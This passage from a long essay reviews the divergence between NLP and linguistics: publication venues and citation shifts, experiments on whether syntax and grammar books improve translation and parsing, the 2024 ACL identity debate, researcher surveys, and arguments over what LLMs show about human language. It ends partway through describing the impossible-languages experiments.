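People who blame incentives point out that doctoral students need publications and that the main conferences accept papers on a fixed yearly schedule. With a public dataset and an existing model, a student can change the training method, compare the new score with the old one and submit a paper within months. A student who wants to work out how a little-studied language marks the source of a speaker's information has to collect examples, settle on categories and convince reviewers that the categories are right, and may still have no score to report.

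Scores are useful to company recruiters, as they were to DARPA, because people can judge them without knowing linguistics. A student who expects to join a company, or a supervisor who must soon renew a grant, therefore has good reason to choose the first project, whatever they think of linguistic theory.

Each step of the argument is reasonable, but the whole is hard to test. The best recent evidence concerns only the choice of where to publish. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) covers about 142,000 papers from 23 conferences and journals between 2010 and 2026. A language model classified about 63,000 of them as NLP papers, using their titles and abstracts but no information about where they had appeared.

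Jurgens then followed 4,181 established NLP authors. Between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, the share of their papers published in general machine learning conferences and journals rose by 8.6 percentage points, and the share in ACL-family venues fell by a similar amount. New researchers also shifted toward machine learning venues. Among those whose first NLP paper as lead author came out in 2019, 84% published most of their first three such papers at ACL venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024. The share who began mainly at machine learning venues rose from 5% to 21%.

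Supervisors do not fully explain this change. Students whose supervisors published mostly at ACL venues were more likely to begin publishing there, but the decline remained when Jurgens accounted for this. He could identify the supervisor's publications for only 31% of the doctoral students in that analysis.

Citations offer a possible motive. Jurgens matched each machine learning paper with the three most similar ACL papers from the same year and compared the logarithms of their citation counts, adding one to each count so that papers without citations could be included. The machine learning papers were ahead by 0.557, which means that one plus the citation count was about 1.75 times as high (e^0.557 ≈ 1.75). For a paper with 20 citations at an ACL conference, this predicts:

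1.75 × (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 36 citations

He also compared papers by the same author, in case better-known researchers preferred machine learning conferences. The advantage grew to 0.777, or about 45 citations in the same example. Authors may still send their strongest work to machine learning conferences, which would produce a gap even if the conference had no effect on citations. Jurgens does not claim that moving a given paper would earn it more citations.

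Researchers can also change venues without changing subject. Using broad subject categories, Jurgens attributed 58% of the gain at machine learning venues to authors submitting the same kinds of work elsewhere. With finer categories, he found that authors who moved had changed their topics more than those who stayed, and that the declining ACL share included work on LLMs and reasoning. His classifier also made more mistakes on machine learning papers, and about a fifth of those it labelled as NLP were about something else.

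If the citation advantage is real, it rewards researchers who write for readers outside NLP. Reviewers at a general machine learning conference have less reason than those at an ACL conference to know what syntacticians have already found, so authors gain less by including those findings. But the move began around 2020, when many ACL papers already contained little linguistic theory. Current incentives may help keep theory marginal, but they cannot have caused its decline in the 1990s.

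## Whether linguistic theory still improved language systems

Researchers who avoided linguistic theory to publish faster lost little as engineers unless theory still improved their systems. Many experiments have tested whether it did, most by adding some linguistic structure to a working system and checking whether its score rose. The result depends heavily on how good the system was beforehand.

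### German verbs and English word order

IBM's early translation models matched single words. By the early 2000s, phrase-based systems had overtaken them. A "phrase" in these systems is any run of neighbouring words with a likely translation, such as "Ich werde" for "I will", whether or not a linguist would call it one.

Phrase-based systems had trouble translating between languages with different word orders. The German for "I will pass on to you the corresponding comments" is, word for word, "I will to you the corresponding comments pass on". After translating "I will", the system had to skip four German words to reach the verb for "pass on". Skipping words lowered a translation's score, so the system often kept the German order.

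In *Clause Restructuring for Statistical Machine Translation* (2005), Collins, Koehn and Kučerová used six hand-written rules to handle the differences between German and English word order. A parser works out the structure of the German sentence. The rules then move the verbs, the subject and the negative word to roughly their English positions, and a phrase-based system translates the result.

The rules also bring together the parts of verbs that German splits in two. In "Wir machen die Tuer auf" ("We open the door"), "machen" alone would usually be translated as "make", but "auf", at the end of the sentence, changes its meaning. Once the two words are side by side, the system can learn to translate them together as "open".

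Collins and colleagues trained the system on about 750,000 pairs of sentences from the European Parliament. They scored it with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On 2,000 test sentences, the rules raised the score from 25.2 to 26.8. Two people also compared translations of 100 shorter sentences made with and without the rules. Both preferred the translation made with the rules in 33 cases and the one made without them in 13.

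Kučerová worked in MIT's linguistics department, so a linguist had helped to improve a statistical system long after Jelinek's remark. The method used only six rules, while a program that learned its own reordering rules for French had needed more than 56,000 for a comparable gain. But the six rules rest on facts about German that any good textbook contains. They are evidence that knowing the grammar of a language still helped, but little evidence of whether engineers needed recent work in syntactic theory.

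### A controlled comparison

Other researchers built grammar into the translation model and reported larger gains. In *SPMT*, Marcu, Wang and colleagues (2006) beat a phrase-based system by 2.64 BLEU points on Chinese. In *A Systematic Comparison of Phrase-Based, Hierarchical and Syntax-Augmented Statistical MT*, Zollmann, Venugopal and colleagues (2008) pointed out that such comparisons were uneven, because the phrase-based systems could move words only four or seven places while the grammar-based ones could move them ten or more.

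Zollmann and colleagues, working at Google, removed this handicap by giving every system the same very large n-gram models of English. They compared a phrase-based system with two that used rules containing gaps. One such rule translates French "ne … pas" as "do not …", whatever fills the gap. The hierarchical system gave all gaps the same label, X. Only the syntax-augmented system used categories from linguistics. It took its labels from Eugene Charniak's parser, so a rule could require a verb in the gap.

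The BLEU scores for translation into English were as follows. Those for Chinese and Arabic are averages over five tests.

| System | Chinese | Urdu | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based, moves of up to 4 words | 34.4 | 18.1 | 53.3 |
| Phrase-based, best limit on moves | 37.0 | 20.2 | 53.4 |
| Hierarchical | 37.8 | 22.1 | 53.0 |
| Syntax-augmented | 38.1 | 22.6 | 53.2 |

For Chinese, the total improvement was 3.7 points. Longer moves accounted for 2.6 points, gaps for 0.8 and grammatical labels for only 0.3. The labels added 0.5 points for Urdu. For Arabic, none of the changes made much difference, apparently because its word order needs less rearranging.

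How much credit linguistics deserves for this depends on what counts as linguistics. The idea that one unit of a sentence can contain another is central to syntax, and it clearly helped with Chinese and Urdu. But the hierarchical system learned its rules from pairs of translated sentences, without being given grammatical categories such as noun and verb.

Zollmann and colleagues tested whether grammatical labels matter more when there is less text to learn from. They gave the Chinese systems a smaller model of English and then cut the translated text to a tenth. The labelled system beat the unlabelled one by 1.1 points with all the translated text, but was 0.3 points behind with a tenth of it.

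BLEU may have hidden part of the benefit of syntax, because it counts matching runs of neighbouring words, which are also the units of a phrase-based system. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) note in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that researchers had suspected since 2005 that BLEU favoured these systems. Human judgements of the German translations support syntax independently of BLEU, though they covered only 100 sentences.

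According to Saphra and colleagues, Google tested promising grammatical systems at full scale, but its statistical translator still relied on a table of phrases when neural networks replaced it in 2016. Syntax had therefore improved translation between some languages well after the field turned away from linguistic theory, but too little to change the main commercial system.

### Learning without hand-made features

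Many statistical programs of the 2000s relied on features, pieces of information that a designer tells the program to use. A feature might be the last letters of a word, or the path through a syntax tree from a noun to a verb. Choosing good features was one of the main ways designers put knowledge of language into these systems.

In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) built a neural network that started from little more than the words themselves. It first learned a list of numbers for each word from about 852 million words of unlabelled text, then trained on four standard tasks: tagging parts of speech, dividing sentences into simple phrases, finding names, and semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom).

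In a section called "The Temptation", they then added some of the linguistic information they had left out. The part-of-speech figures are percentages of words tagged correctly, and the rest are F-measures out of 100.

| Task | Established system | Network alone | Network with addition | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.24 | 97.20 | 97.29 | Last two letters of each word |
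| Simple phrases | 94.29 | 93.63 | 94.32 | Parts of speech |
| Names | 89.31 | 88.67 | 89.59 | A list of 8,000 names |
| Semantic roles | 77.92 | 74.15 | 76.06 | Syntax trees |

On the first three tasks, the network came within a point of systems that experts had spent years refining. On semantic roles, the network alone was almost four points behind. Adding syntax trees closed half that gap, so the trees still contained information that the network had not learned from hundreds of millions of words. The established system had six trees for each sentence, however, while the network had one. When both had a single tree, on a separate set of sentences, the network scored 75.42 and the established system 74.76.

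A designer could still have good reason to leave out the parser. The version that Collobert and colleagues released predicted simple phrases itself instead of using a parser. It scored 75.49 on semantic roles, 2.4 points below the established system, but finished the test in 51 seconds, compared with 6,253 seconds for the other system.

They also objected more generally that work on the features for one task does not carry over to the next, whereas the network's lists of numbers were useful for all four. They conceded that critics could ask why the field should forget its "painfully acquired expertise", and that their own networks depended heavily on earlier research. The tasks also came from that research, and the network learned parts of speech and semantic roles from examples that people had labelled in the Penn Treebank and PropBank.

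### Parsing and neural networks

In 2015, networks with no parser also began to beat the best parser-based systems at labeling semantic roles. Strubell, Verga and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, thought that designers had just not found a good way to give a network syntax. An earlier study had found that a network improved substantially when given correct, human-made syntax trees, but only slightly when given a parser's trees.

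Strubell and colleagues used a Transformer, in which each layer updates the representation of a word by taking a weighted average over all the words in the sentence. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different sets of weights, called attention heads. The network normally learns where to put the weight, but they trained one head to put it on the word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on. In "She saw a sloth", for example, the head links "sloth" to "saw", and later layers can use this link to identify the sloth as what she saw.

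The model beat the previous best by 2.5 points on newspaper text and by more than 3.5 on other kinds of text. This is a good result for syntax, because parsers trained on the *Wall Street Journal* had often done badly on other text. However, the model differed from the previous best ones in more than its use of syntax. Strubell and colleagues also trained it to find parts of speech and verbs at the same time, which may explain some of the gain.

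The advantage shrank when the models started from better representations of words. ELMo, a language model from the same year, represents a word with different numbers in different contexts. With ELMo, the improvement fell to nearly 1 point on news and just over 2 on other text, probably because ELMo had already learned some syntax by predicting words. The title of a follow-up paper, *Syntax Helps ELMo Understand Semantics* (2018), indicates that ELMo had not learned all of it.

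*Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) shows in more detail where parsing helps programs decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The managers next to the professors performed" does not imply "The professors performed", but a program that matches words may treat the second as implied. As with "the keys to the cabinet", the noun nearest the verb is not its subject. Adding a parse to the input improved accuracy on such pairs by 11.3 percentage points for one network and 36.5 for another.

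Some sentences remained difficult even with a parse. In "Since the athlete hid the secretaries introduced the president", the secretaries are the subject of "introduced", not the object of "hid". Parsing helped both networks with such sentences, but they still got only about a fifth right. Parsing also made them worse at some examples that depend on the meanings of particular words. The researchers did not recommend adding a parser to future systems, because parsing takes extra computation and annotated data.

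Goran Glavaš and Ivan Vulić reached a more negative conclusion in 2021. They took networks that had already learned from large amounts of text, trained them to parse using Universal Dependencies treebanks, and then trained them on tests of language understanding. The parsing step had a small and inconsistent effect on the results. This does not directly contradict Strubell and colleagues' findings on semantic roles, because those roles are closely tied to syntax, while a broad test of understanding contains many questions that a syntax tree cannot help to answer.

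### Translating from one grammar book

LLMs now produce and interpret language without any hand-written grammar. Opitz and colleagues describe attempts to combine neural networks with explicit linguistic structures as having mixed results when text is plentiful. The case for linguistic knowledge looks stronger for languages with little text. More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, but few have enough translated sentences to train an ordinary translation system.

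Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a grammar book could help LLMs translate Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that linguists had only recently documented and that was not in the models' training data. They put a 500-page grammar into the prompt and asked the models to translate between Kalamang and English. The models could do so to some extent, which looked like a rare case of linguistic description directly helping a modern system. But as Opitz and colleagues point out, even the largest models did considerably worse than a linguist who had learned Kalamang from the same book.

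A grammar book explains a language in prose and illustrates the explanations with sentences and their translations. Between each sentence and its translation, the linguist usually adds a gloss that identifies each part of each word. In one Kalamang sentence about a dog eating a fish, the gloss for "sor=at" is "fish" plus a marker for the object of the verb.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the explanations from the examples. The explanations had about 81,000 words, and the examples, with some word pairs, had about 18,000. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on all 100 sentences from the original test. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation in both letters and words. The original study had used a version that ignores word order.

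| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five relevant examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

For translation into English, adding the book's explanations to its examples did not improve results. The explanations alone were less useful than a word list. A few examples chosen because they resembled the test sentence worked about as well as the whole book in one direction of translation and better in the other, with less than a hundredth of the text.

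The whole book beat the examples by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since the book's explanations contain Kalamang words that the examples lack. They compared many prompts and found that the score rose steadily with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. Their account is plausible but not conclusive, because prompts with more of the book have more grammar as well as more vocabulary, and the correlation with vocabulary doesn't rule out some effect of grammar.

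When Aycock and colleagues put the examples into a uniform format without glosses, Gemini scored 26.6 on translation into Kalamang. With glosses it scored 33.7, almost as high as with the whole book. Glosses did not improve translation into English. A gloss is a piece of linguistic analysis, so the higher score could mean that Gemini benefited from a linguist's work in a compact form. But a gloss also gives the meaning of each word, and the model may have used only that.

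They repeated the test with Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini could already translate to some degree, using 1,012 sentences for each. The grammar book made almost no difference for Nepali, but it made translations into Guarani worse. Gemini scored 26.6 on these without any help, 25.8 with the examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations.

Explicit grammar was more useful for tasks about grammar. Aycock and colleagues wrote a short summary of Kalamang's main features, such as its word order, from a database that linguists had compiled. Given this summary and the examples, Gemini was better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones than with any other material. It also did best at writing glosses, getting 46.1% of word parts correct, compared with 45.4% with the examples alone and 40.1% with the whole book. The 0.7-point advantage over the examples alone is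 tiny on a test of 97 sentences, but the low score with the whole book suggests that the form of the information matters.

They advise people who want translation systems for such languages to collect translated sentences before writing more description. Part of their argument is practical, because a small translation model they trained on the examples in about an hour scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book. The small model did worse when translating into English.

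That advice fits the models they tested, but Gemini 1.5 Flash was a cheaper model of 2024, and far more capable ones have appeared since. The linguist's higher score also suggests that the explanations contain information a better reader could use, though Aycock and colleagues think the linguist may have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself. The examples also exist only because a linguist recorded, translated and glossed them.

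Other research on languages with little data has found modest benefits from linguistic knowledge. Opitz and colleagues cite studies in which using linguistic features in training helped LLMs handle a wider range of languages, and others that used dictionaries to create more balanced training text. Aycock and colleagues describe another study that gave an LLM an analysis of each word's parts, a dictionary and a summary of a grammar. The grammar added only a little to what the dictionary provided.

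### Data, computation and their limits

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, then all at Google, argued that simple models with a great deal of data usually do better than elaborate models with less. In their view, speech recognition and translation had succeeded because people already transcribe speech and translate documents for their own purposes, which produces huge numbers of examples that a program can learn from. People have little everyday reason to draw syntax trees, so a parser depends on a small amount of expensive annotation.

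In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", quoted by Saphra and colleagues, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued more broadly that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end "by a large margin". He reasoned that building human knowledge into a system often improves it at once, but much more computing power becomes available in little more time than a typical research project takes. A general method can then use that power to outperform the specialised one.

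This describes fairly well what happened to syntax in translation. Six rules about German helped a phrase-based system in 2005, and a little over ten years later neural networks were learning German word order from examples. It also suggests why many researchers no longer try such rules. Saphra and colleagues write that NLP researchers now expect scale to provide most of the improvements that such rules would bring.

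Saphra and colleagues accept the lesson where data is plentiful, but they draw other conclusions from the same history. They call the large n-gram models of the 2000s the first era of LLMs. In 2005, Google's Franz Och showed translation researchers a chart in which accuracy rose with the amount of training text, up to more than a trillion words. Many of the researchers feared their own work had become pointless.

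The chart also showed that each equal gain in accuracy required doubling the amount of text. Zollmann and colleagues had 15.4 million Chinese-English sentence pairs, whereas Kalamang has about 3,300 sentence pairs with English. Reaching the Chinese figure would take about twelve doublings, which is not feasible for a language with so few speakers. Halevy and colleagues' argument has the same limit, because it depends on data that people already produce for other purposes.

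Google's lead did not last either. In 2013 an academic group with modest computers won the annual contest in translation into English by using more efficient software for n-gram models. Neural networks then replaced that approach within a few years. Researchers had been trying them in translation since at least 2006, but few colleagues paid attention for most of that time. Saphra and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep exploring ideas that do not yet outperform the leading methods.

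A supporter of linguistic theory could take some comfort from this. But although syntax and neural networks were both speculative alternatives to phrase-based translation, only neural networks became much better as computers improved.

### Useful grammar and true grammar

All these experiments measure whether a piece of linguistics helps a program with a task, not whether it is true. Gemini translated better from the examples, but that does not make the grammar of Kalamang less accurate. Conversely, a rule can be useful without being a good account of the language. Generative linguists usually treat the end of the clause as the basic position of the German verb. Collins and colleagues' rules move the verb from there to its English position, and they would improve the translation whether or not the linguists are right about the basic position.

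Studies of people give more direct evidence about human language than the performance of language systems does. Lee mentions experiments in which eight-month-old infants learned to divide continuous speech into words from the statistics of which sounds follow one another. These results would support the view that people learn partly from statistics even if statistical translation systems had failed.

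In "On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning", Norvig answers Chomsky's objection that engineering success is irrelevant to science. He agrees that engineering success is not the goal of science, but he regards it as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right.

The statistician Leo Breiman described two research cultures. In one, researchers assume that a fairly simple process produced their data and try to identify it. In the other, they look for any procedure that predicts well, without claiming that nature works the same way. Norvig places Chomsky's search for simple principles closer to the first culture and argues that language is too complicated and irregular for that approach.

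One of Norvig's examples is a parameter in Chomsky's later theory that is supposed to determine whether speakers of a language can leave out a subject pronoun. According to the theory, Spanish speakers can, as in "Tengo hambre" ("I am hungry"), and English speakers cannot. But English speakers do say things like "Not gonna do it. Wouldn't be prudent." Norvig concludes that a theory should describe how likely people are to drop the pronoun in different circumstances, instead of giving each language a single setting.

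A generative linguist can reply that English speakers follow a rule even when they drop the subject. "Was tired" is a good text message, but hardly anyone would write "She left because was tired". English allows speakers to drop the subject mainly at the start of a main clause, while Spanish also allows it in subordinate clauses. A model trained on enough text would probably predict this difference, but the linguist would still want to know why English has it.

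## How far apart the two fields are today

Counting citations is the simplest way to measure how far apart NLP and linguistics are today. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 ACL Anthology papers published between 1965 and 2022. They used a program that assigns a paper to one or more of 23 fields, such as computer science, linguistics or psychology, based on its title and abstract.

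In 1990, about 54% of the citations went to computer science. By 2020 it was 83%. Linguistics received 60.3% of the remainder in 2000 but only 26.9% in 2020, as mathematics and psychology gained ground. Multiplying the two figures for 2020 gives linguistics' rough share of all citations:

17% × 26.9% ≈ 4.6%

An NLP paper with 40 references would therefore cite about two works of linguistics. The same calculation for 2000 requires computer science's share that year, which was between 54% and 83% if it rose steadily. On that assumption, linguistics received between 10% and 28% of all citations in 2000, so its share at least halved in twenty years.

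Wahle and colleagues also measured how widely NLP's citations are spread across fields, using an index that equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of each field's share. The index is 0 if all citations go to one field and 0.5 if two fields get half each. For NLP it fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. The average for all 23 fields rose slightly over roughly the same period, so NLP was not just following a general trend.

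The share of NLP's citations that go to linguistics is still 6.3 percentage points above the average for all fields. The share that goes to computer science is 73.9 points above average, and papers in computer science itself exceed that average by only 32.6 points.

In the other direction, linguists supplied 62.7% of the citations that NLP received from outside computer science in 2000, and 39.6% in 2020. Their share may have fallen because linguists lost interest in NLP, or because other researchers, such as psychologists and mathematicians, began to cite it more. To find out whether linguists lost interest, one would need to know what share of their own references went to NLP in each year.

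### Labels, double counting and self-citation

The fall in citations to linguistics is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. The labelling program is 86% accurate, and its errors matter more for a small field than a large one. If it mistook 2% of the cited computer science papers for linguistics, those errors would make up more than a third of linguistics' 4.6% share. Errors could also create part of the trend, because an older paper on parsing may have "grammar" in its title while a recent one on the same subject may have "neural network".

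Double counting is another difficulty, because a citation to a paper in two fields counts once for each. Suppose an NLP paper cites ten works of computer science, four of which the program also labels as linguistics. Linguistics then accounts for 4 of the 14 counted citations, or 29%. If the program labels those four works as computer science alone, the share for linguistics falls to zero, although the citations are the same. Wahle and colleagues found that NLP papers carry fewer field labels than they used to, so something like this may have happened on a large scale.

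NLP also cites itself much more than it used to. Other papers in the Anthology received 5% of its citations in 1980, 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. Many of these papers probably count as computer science even when they are about treebanks or morphology. If all of them do, excluding them raises linguistics' share of the remaining citations in 2020 to about 7.6%. By 2022 NLP cited itself about as much as the average field does. Some of the apparent retreat from other fields is normal for a small field that grows, since researchers in 1980 had few NLP papers to cite.

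The linguistics that NLP researchers do cite is old. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) found that the linguistics and mathematics papers cited in NLP were about 13 years old on average, compared with 4.1 years for engineering papers. It suggests that NLP researchers respect the foundational work. But they may also have stopped following current linguistics, much as Sparck Jones complained in 1996.

Some researchers don't consider linguistics a separate field from NLP. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026), a study of 2,031 papers that combine NLP with social science, counts both computer science and linguistics as part of NLP's own field. About 41% of the references in those papers went to other disciplines, a figure that excludes citations to linguistics.

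### From ACL conferences to machine learning conferences

Citation counts that stop in 2022 miss most of what has happened since ChatGPT appeared that November. The newest evidence concerns where NLP researchers publish. Jurgens followed 4,181 established authors who had each published at least three NLP papers by 2020, with NLP making up at least half of their output, and who continued to publish on the subject afterwards. For each author and year, he calculated the share of papers in each of three groups of conferences and journals, then averaged these shares.

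| Where the papers appeared | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ACL conferences and journals | about 80% | 63% |
| General machine learning | about 4% | 31% |
| General AI | 19% | 7% |

The ACL's share held steady until 2020 and then began to fall. Machine learning's gain came partly from the ACL and partly from the two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. This gain is larger than Jurgens's figure of 8.6 points, which compares averages over two six-year periods.

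Because the study follows the same people, the arrival of newcomers with different habits cannot explain the result. Jurgens also moved the dividing year between 2017 and 2022 and found the shift each time. However, the study includes only people who had specialised in NLP before 2020. This makes some movement away from the field likely, since a person who publishes only at ACL conferences can change only by publishing elsewhere.

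This could be the start of a second split, between NLP and its own society, the ACL. Papers that changed the field, including the one that introduced GPT-3, appeared at machine learning conferences. The ACL has kept its share partly because in 2020 it started Findings, a series for sound papers not accepted at the main conference. The main conferences' share of the authors' papers fell by 19.2 percentage points between the two periods, while Findings' share rose by 14.8.

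But "split" is too strong a word so far. Established NLP researchers still publish most of their work with the ACL, and the most-cited among them have moved away from it least. The fields also remain separate in their citations. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traced links between 32,559 papers from NLP, machine learning and computer vision. Links within each field were more common than chance would predict, and most links between fields were less common. The machine learning papers all came from one conference, NeurIPS, and end in 2024, so the study could have missed a recent merger.

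Neither study measures contact with linguistics. When an engineer moves from an ACL conference to NeurIPS, contact with a phonologist at ACL is reduced only if the two had been reading each other's papers. That possible loss is why the ACL's identity has become a subject of dispute.

### Whether the ACL is an AI conference

The dispute became public at the ACL's 2024 meeting in Bangkok, when its president, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, gave an address titled *ACL Is Not an AI Conference* (Bender, 2024). She accepted machine learning as a useful source of techniques but objected to AI as a goal. In her account, NLP researchers ask how languages differ, how they carry information, and how well a technique works for a particular purpose, while people in AI ask how to build machines that think like humans or surpass them.

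Bender argued that trying to prove a machine intelligent leads to bad research. She said researchers use tests for unsuitable purposes and train models on so much text that nobody can be sure it excludes the test questions. She also blamed the focus on AI for poor reviewing, saying that reviewers dismiss papers that don't use LLMs, that study one language in careful detail, or that make only modest claims. Her examples of work unrelated to AI were papers from the same meeting on Thai discourse and on writing glosses automatically from recorded speech.

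Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher, published a reply the same day, *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (Goldberg, 2024). He agreed that ACL is not an AI conference but thought Bender had attacked a straw man. In his view, she had described the AI of certain billionaires and companies, and hardly any academic AI conference would fit that description. He also rejected her view of what counts as research on language. At first he too had felt that research on reasoning was "not about language anymore", but he changed his mind because people reason in language and communication requires reasoning.

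Goldberg's other claim, which matters more for the relationship with linguistics, is that the ACL is not a place for computational linguistics, despite its name. He defines computational linguistics as the use of computing to answer questions about language. He says that it is very hard to get such papers accepted at the ACL, and that people who write them would feel lonely at the conference. He recommends a separate society for them, the Society for Computation in Linguistics. If he is right, the two fields have already split, as others fear they will.

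ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*, written by a computational linguist, responds to both Goldberg and Bender. It says that Goldberg overlooks the many computational linguists who take part in the ACL, and that AI is only a marketing term. It confirms part of Bender's complaint about reviewers. One reviewer gave a linguistics paper a very low mark because its machine learning methods were well known, and missed that those methods had settled a theoretical question about the languages. But it adds that senior reviewers often correct such judgements. It also proposes renaming the society the Association for Computing and Language.

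The prizes at the Bangkok meeting also count against Goldberg's description. One best-paper award went to a study of whether language models can learn languages that humans cannot, and another to work on reconstructing the ancestors of related languages. Both are linguists' questions. Yet a prize committee can honour work that most people at the conference ignore. Zhang (2025), in *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, tried to find out what readers use. He had an LLM sort about 21,000 papers from the three main NLP conferences into 25 topics, and compared each topic's average citations with the average for all papers:

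Impact of a topic = average citations of its papers / average citations of all papers

A value above 1 means the topic gets more attention than usual. Language modelling was well above 1 in all four types of source Zhang examined (research papers, patents, the media and policy documents). Phonology and morphology, linguistic theory and psycholinguistics, and discourse were below 1 in all four. Syntax was above average in patents, probably because parsing and tagging have practical uses. These results show which papers readers inside and outside the field want, but not whether the gap is growing, since Zhang could not date all the citations.

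Philip Resnik, who had co-edited *The Balancing Act* thirty years earlier, raised this worry in the opening keynote of the ACL's 2026 annual meeting. According to Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he said that the field was suffering from a "success catastrophe". He said researchers used to study "language as language", meaning the properties that make it distinctive and human, but most now treat it as a way to get information into and out of an AI system. He warned that if that is all they do, the ACL will become one more machine learning conference.

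Resnik is less hopeful than Church, who compares the field to a pendulum. Resnik thinks the swings that used to correct the field's excesses no longer do so, because a few organisations hold the power and everyone has converged on methods that need enormous resources. In *A New Balancing Act* (2026), the abstract of a later version of the talk, he compares the present upheaval with the statistical revolution and judges it even faster. His claim about the pendulum is hard to test, because count-based methods also looked unstoppable in 2000, until neural networks replaced them.

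### What NLP researchers say they want

Opinion surveys suggest that NLP researchers value linguistics more than their citations imply. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), asking for their own views and their guesses at what their colleagues would say. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two ACL papers in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified.

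| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| NLP should do more to include insights from fields such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
| Larger versions of existing methods will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

Half of the respondents agreed that explicit structures from linguistic theory would be necessary to solve some important practical problems, and 61% thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would clearly draw on specific findings from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. The second result surprised Michael and colleagues, because the leading systems of 2022 did not clearly draw on such findings.

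The sample was not representative. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of ACL members, and many people had heard of the survey through Twitter. University researchers, who made up most of the sample, were also keener on other fields than company researchers were (85% to 68%). Still, the 68% is well above what people guessed.

Many researchers want more contact with other fields, yet there is little of it. Michael and colleagues suspect this is because few know how to get useful results from it. Incentives may matter too, since researchers who think their colleagues are uninterested have reason to avoid such work. The survey answers may also be out of date. ChatGPT appeared five months after the survey closed, and LLMs have since taken over many of the tasks respondents had in mind, without using explicit linguistic structures.

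A newer survey supports Bender on one point. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) received complete answers from 303 researchers in NLP, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields. Only 16.2% saw developing intelligent systems as a goal of their research. Because the sample mixes fields, the figure for NLP alone could differ.

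NLP researchers' working lives changed faster than their opinions. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history in 2025. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on his students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student there, said of a 2023 conference, "It had stopped feeling like NLP, and more like AI." Julian Michael, who led the 2022 survey, now describes himself as an AI alignment researcher.

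The two fields also still share researchers. Six of the 19 people Quanta interviewed held posts in linguistics, some jointly with computer science or data science. Its journalists chose whom to interview, so this proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole. But several of the six were using LLMs to study questions that theoretical linguists care about.

### What LLMs show about human language

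Generative linguists have long argued that children hear too little evidence to work out the grammar of their language from scratch, and so must be born with some of its principles. In 2023 Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* that LLMs acquire grammar without any such principles, by predicting text. He also argued that they learn syntax and meaning together, instead of treating syntax as a separate system, using the probabilities that Chomsky had called useless.

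Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull took the opposite view that year in a *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They argued that a language model can learn humanly impossible languages as easily as English. If so, it cannot explain why human languages have the form they do, because a theory of human language should rule some languages out.

Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied to Piantadosi in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. He repeated Chomsky's old objection that probability is not the same as grammaticality. He also pointed to properties that languages worldwide share but that there is no reason to expect from a general learning program.

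Piantadosi's argument is strong against the claim that nobody could learn grammar without innate principles, but weaker as an account of how children learn it, because commercial LLMs train on far more language than anyone hears in a lifetime. Millière therefore sees more promise in models trained under controlled conditions, on about as much language as a child might get. Researchers can use these models as artificial learners, changing their training data or what is built into them and observing the effect. He considers the evidence so far tentative.

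### Training models on impossible languages

One of the prize-winning papers from Bangkok, *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), put Chomsky's claim to such a test. Julie Kallini, Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues created languages that no human community could plausibly speak. They started with a collection of about 100 million words of English, chosen to approximate the number a child hears by the early teens, and altered every sentence by rule to make a new version of the collection.

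Some versions scrambled the words. In the most extreme, each sentence was in a fresh random order. In others, all sentences of the same length were rearranged in the same way, or words moved only within a small group of neighbours. A subtler set of languages had a rule that depends on counting. The researchers removed the ending from present-tense verbs and put a separate marker in the sentence to show whether the verb was singular (S) or plural (P):

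| Language | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | She feeds the old grey horse |
| Comparison language: marker straight after the verb | She feed S the old grey horse |
| Impossible language: marker four words after the verb | She feed the old grey horse S |

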